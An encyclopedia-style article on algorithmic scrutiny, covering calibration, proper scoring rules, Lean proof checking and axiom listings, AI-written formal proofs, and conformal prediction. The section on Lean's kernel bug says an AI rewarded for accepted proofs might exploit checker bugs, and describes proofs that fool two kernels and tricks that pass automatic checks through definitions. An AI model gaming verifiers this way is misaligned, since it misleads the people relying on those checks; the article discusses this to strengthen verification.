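# Algorithmic scrutiny: systems that report their uncertainties and assumptions for automatic checking

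## What it means for a system to disclose what it does not know

Algorithmic scrutiny means designing computer systems to report their uncertainties and assumptions in a form that another program can check. These reports can range from a single probability to a list of the axioms behind a mathematical proof. Automated systems produce far more outputs than people can review, and an output alone, such as a refused loan, gives a reviewer little basis for judging it. If the output comes with the conditions under which it holds, software can test those conditions every time. The term covers work done under several names in fields that include statistics, control engineering and safety assurance.

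Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. For one applicant, the model outputs a decision to lend and a 0.70 probability of repayment. It also reports that it was designed for people aged 21 to 65 with at least two years of credit history, and that income and existing debt were the most important inputs. A program can check something about each of these statements, but each check requires different information.

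| Statement | What a program can compare it with | What passes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: lend | The bank's rule, for example "lend at 0.65 or above" | Whether 0.65 is a sensible threshold |
| Probability of repayment: 0.70 | Repayment records of many loans with the same stated probability | Whether 0.70 was right for this applicant |
| Built for ages 21 to 65, two years of credit history | The applicant's file | Conditions nobody wrote down, such as a stable job market |
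| Income and debt mattered most | The model's outputs after a program changes those inputs | Whether income and debt ought to matter most |

A program can check the age range in milliseconds, but checking the probability takes years. For rejected applicants, checking it is impossible because nobody learns whether they would have repaid the loan.

A *disclosure* is a structured statement that a system makes about its uncertainty, its assumptions, its reasons or its own conduct. The probability, the intended population and the list of influential inputs are all disclosures, and some language models now also report whether they followed their instructions. An *assumption* is a condition that must hold for the output to be valid, such as the age range here. The *checker* is the program that accepts, rejects or scores a disclosure, and the *reference* is what the checker compares it with, which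 here is the bank's rule, the applicant's file or the repayment records. A checker may itself be an AI model, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that somebody then has to ask who audits it.

Checkers catch false statements well but often miss omissions. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (Gray, 2024) discusses lending models trained on few applicants from a minority ethnic group. Such a model combines two facts in one number: people with similar finances differ in whether they default, and the model has little evidence about this group. It cannot output "not enough information", so a risk-averse model rejects the applicant. The disclosure may omit this lack of evidence without containing a false sentence. Gray recommends that the model output an interval. A result of 29% to 33% suggests a stable estimate,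 while one of 5% to 95% is too wide to rely on. A checker will notice a missing interval only if someone has already specified that one is required.

Even a complete and true disclosure can pass a check that tests for the wrong thing. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black defendants had received a high score nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were fair by another standard, since a given score meant about the same risk in either group. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the two sides relied on the same data and differed over the specification. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people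 with a low score are later re-arrested. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people score high, but in group B only 200 of 1,000 do. Of the 600 people in A who are never re-arrested, 200 had a high score, or 33%. In B the figure is 80 of 720, or 11%. A program could confirm either fairness claim without settling which one the courts needed. The difference between what someone formally stated and what people meant or needed is called the *specification gap*.

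### Where the uncertainty comes from

A loan decision can be doubtful for at least five reasons: noise in the world, too little data, a wrong model, a changed environment or an ambiguous instruction. A system can estimate noise and lack of data from its training data, inputs and calculations, but these estimates depend on its model. It can detect a changed environment if the change shows in its inputs, and it can flag an ambiguous instruction if it has more than one reading to compare. A wrong model usually becomes apparent only when outcomes are known or someone brings in outside knowledge.

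When two loan applicants have identical files but only one repays, the difference is noise. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines the aleatoric part as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases with the same inputs x, and counts everything else as epistemic. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues accept that, under this definition, "irreducible" noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. A die roll is pure chance to someone who records nothing about the throw, but it would be predictable to someone who had measured every movement of the die. Similarly, the bank could reduce the noise in its predictions by recording how long each applicant has held a job.

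Lack of data shows up as disagreement among models that fit the past about equally well. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) splits the total variance of a prediction into the average variance within the plausible models and the variance between their predictions. Suppose a bank has two lending models with equal support in the data, and one puts the probability of repayment at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. Their average is 0.7, with a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average variance within the models is (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17, which is noise, and the variance between them is 0.04, which is ignorance. If both models had put repayment at 0.7, the bank would have seen the same average, but all 0.21 would have been noise. More data would do little in that case, though it would help when the models disagree, and the bank cannot tell the two cases apart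 from the probability alone.

This arithmetic fails when every candidate model is wrong in the same way, because the models then agree, the variance between them is small, and the system reports confidence. Some researchers argue that large neural networks are flexible enough for this to be a minor worry. Gruber and colleagues reject this argument because it assumes that the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) observes more generally that any estimate of noise must rest on the model's own probability distribution, which is most likely wrong, and that nobody can measure its distance from the true distribution without having the true one. The model's variables and categories may also be inadequate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats uncertainty about their adequacy as a separate kind, which different fields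 have called ontological, deep or Knightian uncertainty.

A changed environment is easy to detect when a 19-year-old applies for a loan and the lender's model was built for people over 21, but hard to detect when a recession begins and applicants stop repaying, because the applicants and their files look the same as before. Haußmann and colleagues call the gap between the old and new conditions "typically unobservable", and add that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under such a shift depends on the method used to produce it.

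The signal can be weak even when the inputs do change. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a classifier of facial expressions that computed one score for ambiguity and another for shift. It evaluated both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. The ambiguity score had an AUROC of 0.897 for detecting faces on which human annotators disagreed. The shift score averaged only 0.599 for detecting digitally corrupted images, hardly better than the ambiguity score's 0.587 on the same task. It reached 0.699 with the heaviest corruption of the five main types. When part of the face was hidden, it did worse than a single model's top probability. These are artificial corruptions on one task, and other methods may do better, but a checker that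 relied on this shift score would miss many corrupted images.

An ambiguous instruction is a different problem, because no fact about the applicants resolves it. A bank that asks for "good customers" may mean people who pay on time or people who bring in money, and someone who pays late fees may be a good customer only in the second sense. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies ambiguous task definitions as aleatoric uncertainty, though it acknowledges that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has limits. The bank could remove the ambiguity by answering one question, even though the label "aleatoric" suggests that nothing can be done. The system needs a way to notice when the two readings lead to different decisions, and to ask which one the bank means.

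### Calibration and the Brier score

The simplest way for a system to disclose uncertainty is to state a probability. Such probabilities are usually tested for *calibration*, which means that they match observed frequencies, so that claims made at 70% come true about 70% of the time. The test needs many cases. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 70% chance of repaying, independently of one another, about 700 will repay, with a standard deviation of 14.5. A count of 550 would be about ten standard deviations too low, which is strong evidence that the model is miscalibrated. Among 20 borrowers, the expected count is 14 and the standard deviation is about 2, so 11 repayments, also 55%, would be only weak evidence. Gray's lending models have the least evidence about small groups, and a checker is also least able to detect miscalibration there.

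*The frame problem in quantitative practice* points out that a model is calibrated only relative to a reference class, a group of cases that someone has chosen to count together. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 0.70 probability of repaying, and 900 of them are salaried and 100 self-employed. If 648 of the salaried and 52 of the self-employed repay, the total is 700 and the model is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but its estimate for the self-employed is 18 percentage points too high. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the field, argues that a measure of uncertainty for the individual case matters more in practice than an average one, and an applicant would surely want the individual measure. But each applicant either repays or does not, once, so a checker can only approximate the individual case by looking at groups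 of similar people.

Calibration by itself also rewards a lazy forecaster, who can state the average rate for everybody and pass. A scoring rule attaches a penalty to each forecast instead. The rule is *proper* if the honest report has the best expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If the model reports r, and the outcome y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, the penalty is (r − y)². When the true probability of repayment is p, the expected penalty is

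p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from noise in the world, and the choice of report doesn't change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. With p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1. The plain distance between r and y would be a worse penalty, though it looks just as reasonable, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of certainty. A developer who trained a model against that rule would be training it to exaggerate.

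The checker never observes p, only outcomes, and it averages the penalties over many of them. A proper rule does not make a forecast well informed, because a forecaster with a mistaken belief still expects the lowest penalty from reporting that belief. The average can also hide large errors about small groups. In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, stating 0.70 for everybody gives an average penalty of 0.21 per loan, while stating the correct 0.72 for the salaried and 0.52 for the self-employed gives 0.2064. The Brier score is lower for the better forecast, a difference the overall calibration test could not detect, but an error of 18 points for a tenth of the customers changes the score by less than 0.004. A bank that cares about the self-employed has to tell the checker to score them separately.

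### Earlier proposals and other names

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for systems that detect when their training data leave a case undetermined and then notify a person, which it terms inductive ambiguity identification. It illustrates the problem with an old parable about an army classifier that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, until researchers noticed that it had learned to distinguish brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The proposed system would detect that it had no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask a person about that case. The agenda also includes a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier sorted insects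 on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

Of the methods they describe, the closest is "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The program keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and classifies a new case only when all of them agree. For a sunny picture of an American tank, the hypotheses "tank type matters" and "brightness matters" give different answers, so the program outputs a special symbol and a person supplies the label. The number of such requests is limited, and under the right conditions the program makes no serious errors. However, efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires one hypothesis in the set to be correct. KWIK therefore still has the problem of the wrong model. If nobody had given the program a hypothesis about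 tank type, the remaining ones could have agreed on brightness, and the program would never have requested a label.

Taylor and colleagues also took up a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano that a system should output an action together with a report that helps an overseer judge it. A program that writes a story, for example, would list the works it had borrowed from. Taylor and colleagues could not say what form the report should take in general. A format designed to expose plagiarism, and perhaps hidden messages, may not cover a third offence that its designers did not think of, so omission was an open problem for the idea from early on.

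The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey by Richard Mallah, listed three related research topics. Detailed audit trails are protected logs of what a system encounters, infers and decides, like an aircraft's black box. Report sufficiency concerns how much to tell human operators so that they are informed but not overwhelmed; Mallah suggested that systems should log and report more when risk or uncertainty is high. Causal accounting means trying to separate causes from correlations in automated explanations. Mallah had human readers in mind. Automatic checking is somewhat different, because a program can read a log of any length but needs a fixed format or some other way to interpret it.

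Related work treats disclosure as a matter of accountability. The *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* ask developers to "identify, log, and articulate" sources of error and uncertainty. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, by Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, treats uncertainty estimates, much like explanations, as something an organisation owes to the people affected. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends audit trails and outside auditing of developers' claims. The broadest term is auditability, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. The paper also mentions "reviewability", an alternative term that stresses documentation and logs. Algorithmic scrutiny is narrower than any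 of these, because the system itself reports its uncertainties and assumptions and a program checks them.

### Testing assumptions in the world

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that the products of data analysis should disclose their limits and the assumptions behind them, but that disclosure is not enough. An assumption can be false from the start, which he calls modelling error, or become false later because the world has changed, which he calls concept drift. In his view, only regular measurement against the world can control either risk.

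Kroll's credit examples show how a bad model could pass a check that covers only its disclosures. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and so repay more often. It could accurately report that clothing mattered, and its probabilities could be calibrated. Kroll would still reject it, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily game the model. In another example, a lender raises the scores of a minority group that its model has under-rated. If the model is bad at telling which members of the group are good risks, the higher scores may lead to loans that people cannot repay, and defaults in the group may rise. The correction would then have changed the population that the model describes. For the same reason, Kroll separates whether a system meets its specification from whether the specification is right. Meeting the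 specification shows that a system is fit for its purpose only if the specification reflects that purpose.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on a reference that may come late or not exist. True outcomes are often delayed or unavailable once a system is in use, so Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors continuously estimate the risk of a violation instead of waiting for a verdict. Even that estimate requires some data. Kanellopoulos (2018), in *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, examined a large financial institution that sorted users of its mobile and web platform by digital literacy, to offer advanced functions to some and basic ones to the rest. The institution controlled its data well and had chosen methods that were fairly easy to explain. However, it had no benchmark and no labelled examples of literate and non-literate users, so it could not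 check whether the classifications were correct.

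## Proof checkers that list the axioms a proof relies on

Automatic checking works best in mathematics because a checker can apply a fixed set of logical rules immediately, without waiting for outcomes. The simplest examples are *certifying algorithms*, which return an answer with evidence that a much simpler program can verify.

Suppose a host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who refuse to sit together. Seating them is the problem of two-colouring a graph, with guests as nodes and an edge between each pair on the list. Each node gets one of two colours, and no edge may join two nodes of the same colour. If a seating plan exists, a certifying program outputs it, and the checker confirms that the two guests in each pair sit at different tables. If no plan exists, the program outputs an odd cycle, such as a ring of five guests in which each refuses to sit with the next. The checker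 confirms that all five pairs are on the list and that five is odd. No plan can seat this ring, because tables have to alternate around it, which puts the first and fifth guests at the same table even though they refuse to sit together.

The program finds this evidence while searching for a seating plan. It seats one guest at table 1, puts that guest's enemies at table 2, puts their enemies at table 1, and so on. If two enemies end up at the same table, the program traces the chain of feuds back from each of them to the guest where the chains meet. Either both chains have an even number of feuds or both have an odd number, so adding the feud between the two enemies gives an odd cycle. The checker doesn't rely on how the program found the evidence, so a correct checker will reject bad evidence even if a bug in the program produced it. However, if the host forgot to list a feud, the checker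 will accept a plan that seats those two enemies at the same table.

Other problems may need much longer evidence. A SAT solver looks for a way to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. If it finds one, anybody can check it quickly. If none exists, the solver writes a log of new clauses, each following from earlier ones by simple steps, until it reaches a contradiction. Take the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or z" and "not x or not z". The log might begin with the clause "x". To test it, the checker supposes that x is false. The first clause then requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false, so x must be true. Then the last two clauses require z to be both true and false, so no setting works.

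In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to produce a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They showed that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, the three numbers in some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, must all have the same colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured so that this doesn't happen. The proof is too long for a person to read, but a program can check it line by line. This check does not show whether the clauses correctly express the question about triples, so someone has to examine the encoding separately.

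### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, applies the same division of labour to mathematics in general. It is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs in a language that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI has changed this work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

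A very small Lean theorem looks like this:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The statement is `2 + 2 = 4`. The proof is a call to `decide`, one of many *tactics*, which are programs that construct proofs. Tactics can be complicated, and people or AI systems can write new ones, but each must produce a proof term, an expression that contains the complete derivation. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that the term obeys Lean's logical rules and proves the statement. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid term, the kernel should reject it, just as the seating checker rejects a bad plan.

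The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those behind the other theorems it cites. Three listings might read:

```
'four' does not depend on any axioms
'excludedMiddle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'unfinished' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second theorem, that every statement is either true or false, is an example from *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual. Its listing raises no concern, because the three axioms in it are a standard part of Lean's logic. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. `Quot.sound` allows related things to count as equal, as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock do on a clock face.

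The third listing shows that a proof is unfinished. An author who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that when the gap is in a lemma several files away, the editor still shows its marks of success next to the final theorem, and only the listing exposes the problem.

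A list of axioms can also show that a proof relies on compiled code. Some proofs save time by running a compiled program, for example to add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The kernel accepts the result without repeating the calculation, so the proof's correctness depends on Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each such calculation as an axiom with `_native` in its name.

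Any other name in the listing is an extra assumption that somebody added. For example, an author could declare an axiom called `false_is_true` and use it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot determine whether a new axiom is consistent with the old ones, but it will list the axiom, and a program can compare the listing with the three standard names. A project can also store the expected listing in its files, so that an automatic test fails if a library update adds an axiom.

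Lean computes the list of axioms from the proof itself, so an author cannot forget to list one. This is a large advantage over the lending model in the previous section, whose developers decide what it reports. But the list covers only axioms. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Yakov Pechersky proved that 3 = 4 on the assumption that 1 = 2, and Lean reported no axioms. The false assumption is a condition in the theorem's statement, so a person has to read the statement to find it.

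### Why a second checker matters

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. According to de Moura, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of data type. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

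A mathematician is unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but an AI system rewarded in training for accepted proofs might find one, since exploiting the bug can be easier than proving the theorem. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

An independently written checker is less likely to have the same bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. It can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Another independent checker, nanoda, did not have the bug that Kumar exploited. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time, which Kumar had also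 demonstrated. An attacker who searches for a proof that deceives both checkers can succeed much more often than the one time in a million expected if each checker independently missed one bad proof in a thousand.

Rute (2025) argued that an external checker should itself determine which axioms a proof relies on instead of using `#print axioms`, because that command is part of the user interface and may have its own bugs.

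Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious. A trusted person writes a challenge file that states the theorem without proving it, and the other party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do, and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge exactly, that every chosen kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The example configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits the three standard axioms. Comparator will still accept a proof of the wrong theorem if the trusted person made a mistake in the challenge file.

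### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have similar formulas. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, each is a sum with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it in roughly n³ steps for an n × n matrix. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that have such a shortcut, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent.

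Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent requires at least about 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, where c is a positive constant, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, this equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). That exponent grows without limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the number of operations used by the best known method, which is about 2ⁿ.

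Lean verified every step from the axioms to the formal theorem. Anthropic's formal proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Aaronson thinks this kind of certification goes well beyond what journals demand. Anthropic released the proof before any mathematician had checked it, so Lean's kernel did one part of a referee's job, checking the argument for errors.

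That left people to compare the formal definitions of circuits, VP and VNP with Valiant's, and to understand why the proof works. The definitions involve little more than polynomials and arithmetic, so comparing them is probably easier than in most fields. Within a day, Fortnow had described how Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases, and Aaronson had compared the two companies' methods.

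The theorem's conditions still require care. In number systems of characteristic 2, 1 + 1 equals 0, so subtraction is the same as addition. The permanent then equals the determinant and is easy to compute, so a formal lower bound for the permanent that omitted this exception would be false. Anthropic's paper separates VP from VNP over every field, including those of characteristic 2. Those fields require a different polynomial, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains.

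The theorem does not settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computer circuits, so a task that is hard for them may be easy for ordinary circuits. On 3 December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

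### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long calculated with it successfully, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem, requires both a construction of the theory and a proof that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive amount of energy. OpenAI's theorem covers only the construction.

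Lean confirmed that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe, examined what Lean could not check. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that in early November the committee was checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the written treatment.

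Their task was harder than the comparison for VP ≠ VNP because the theorem asserts that something exists. Someone could prove such a theorem by constructing a simpler object that meets the stated conditions. For example, a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy the general axioms of quantum field theory, so a theorem about Yang–Mills theory needs conditions that rule out such a theory. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and the construction passed them, which showed that OpenAI had built the right object.

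The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. An axiom listing does not show such omissions, because it records only logical dependencies. The kernel will accept a valid proof whether or not it cites the paper its main idea came from.

The mass gap remains unproven, so the million-dollar prize is still open, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*. The theorem also leaves out quarks, the particles that gluons bind together in protons and neutrons. More than a year earlier, Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, had presented 9,250 lines of Lean as a proof of both existence and the mass gap, and said the code contained no added axioms and no `sorry`. The code's final theorem concerns objects that satisfy a condition named `is_pure_su3_ym`. The name suggests Yang–Mills theory, but the theorem's meaning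 depends on how the code defines that condition, which a clean axiom listing does not show.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a formal version that looks right and compiles. But it is false, because it allows a, b and c to be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would eventually notice this mistake, because nobody could prove this version.

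A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. Suppose an author writes "for all positive a, b and c, there is an n of 3 or more for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ", where the theorem requires "for every n of 3 or more". The weak version has a short proof. If a³ + b³ differs from c³, then n = 3 works. If they are equal, c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and n = 4 works. Lean would accept this proof, the axiom listing would show nothing wrong, and the author could still name the result `FermatsLastTheorem`. This is an extreme case of the specification gap, because the proof is valid but the theorem it proves is far weaker than the one the author meant.

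Deriving known consequences from the formal statement can reveal such a mismatch. The real theorem implies, with n = 3, that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, but the weak version gives no direct way to prove this. The Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests served a similar purpose. To check whether a statement is too strong, a program can search for counterexamples among small numbers, and it would immediately find the zeros in Xena's example. A language model can also translate a formal statement back into ordinary language so that a person or another model can compare it with the original, but a suggestive theorem name may mislead the translating model just as easily as a person.

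These methods supplement reading but do not replace it. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tested seven tiny Lean files, all of which built successfully. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. The axiom listing exposed two of the tricks, and replaying the proofs through a kernel exposed another, which had skipped the kernel during the build. The other three tricks passed every automatic check, including nanoda's, because they lay in the definitions or types, so only a person who read the statement and definitions could catch them.

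Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's main result without any trick. Xena examined OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers and found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A checker could detect many such cases if each paper named the exact result that its code proves.

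Critics have also objected that a formal proof may differ from the written one. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) cites an argument of this kind by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen. Such a difference matters to a reader who wants to know whether the written argument is sound, but the formal proof still establishes the theorem, provided the formal statement is right.

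Checking the statement can be a large job. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since most errors in them would have made the classification false and impossible to prove. An error that only weakened the statement could still have gone unnoticed.

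## Prediction sets and the automatic test of their main assumption

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any model into a *prediction set*, a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. A large set indicates that the prediction is uncertain. No proof checker can establish how far a patient's blood pressure will fall after treatment, but statisticians can prove a limit on how often prediction sets will miss the true answer. This guarantee depends on one main assumption about the data, which a program can test while the system is in use.

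### How to build a prediction set

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, trace to work published in 2002. A developer trains a model on part of the data and holds out n other cases whose answers are known. A program then does the following:

1. It gives each held-out case a score for how badly the model fits the true answer. If the answer is a number, the score can be the distance between prediction and outcome. For a multiple-choice question, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
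2. It sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ and a is the error rate that the developer will accept. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For each new case, it reports every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose a model of blood pressure has a threshold of 6 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for the next patient, the program reports a range of 6 to 18 mmHg. If the threshold for a multiple-choice test is 0.85, the program reports every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.06 and D 0.04, the set is {A, B}. If it gives A 0.95, the set is {A}.

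The program can't rule out any answers when it has too few held-out cases. With 8 cases and the same error rate, k would be 9, but there are only 8 scores, so the program has to report every possible answer.

The guarantee follows from *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the same cases is equally probable, so that past and new cases are statistically alike. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack also satisfy it, even though each card changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence.

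The proof is short. Take the n held-out scores and add the score that the new case gets with its true answer. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out score, which means that it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1. Therefore

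P(the set contains the true answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − a.

With 99 held-out cases this is exactly 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

The proof holds even when the model is poor. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the sets, so coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. As Barber and colleagues point out, a program could meet any coverage target by reporting every possible answer with that probability and no answer the rest of the time. The 90% is an average over the possible samples of held-out cases. For a single sample of 99, the share of future cases covered typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and for a sample of 999 by about 1 point.

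### Betting against exchangeability

If a bank calibrates its prediction sets during a boom and uses them in a recession, the data are not exchangeable, because their order matters. A program can look for such violations as outcomes arrive, using a *conformal test martingale*. The program makes a series of bets that are fair if the data are exchangeable but can be profitable if they are not.

For each new case, the program computes a p-value. This is roughly the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with a random adjustment for ties. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a recession makes the model's errors larger, the p-values cluster near 0.

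The program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, and the program gains nothing on average. But if they were all 0.1, the wealth would pass 100 after 14 cases. Nobody knows beforehand whether the p-values will tend to be low or high, so practical versions divide the wealth between this bet, the opposite bet and no bet, and keep moving a little of it between them.

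If exchangeability holds, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the program stops betting once it has 100. The game is fair, so its expected wealth at any later time is still 1. If it has reached 100 by then with probability q, its expected wealth is at least 100q, so q cannot exceed 1/100. This limit applies however long the program runs. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) notes in *Betting on Moments* that an ordinary significance test lacks this property, because repeating it after every new case raises the rate of false alarms.

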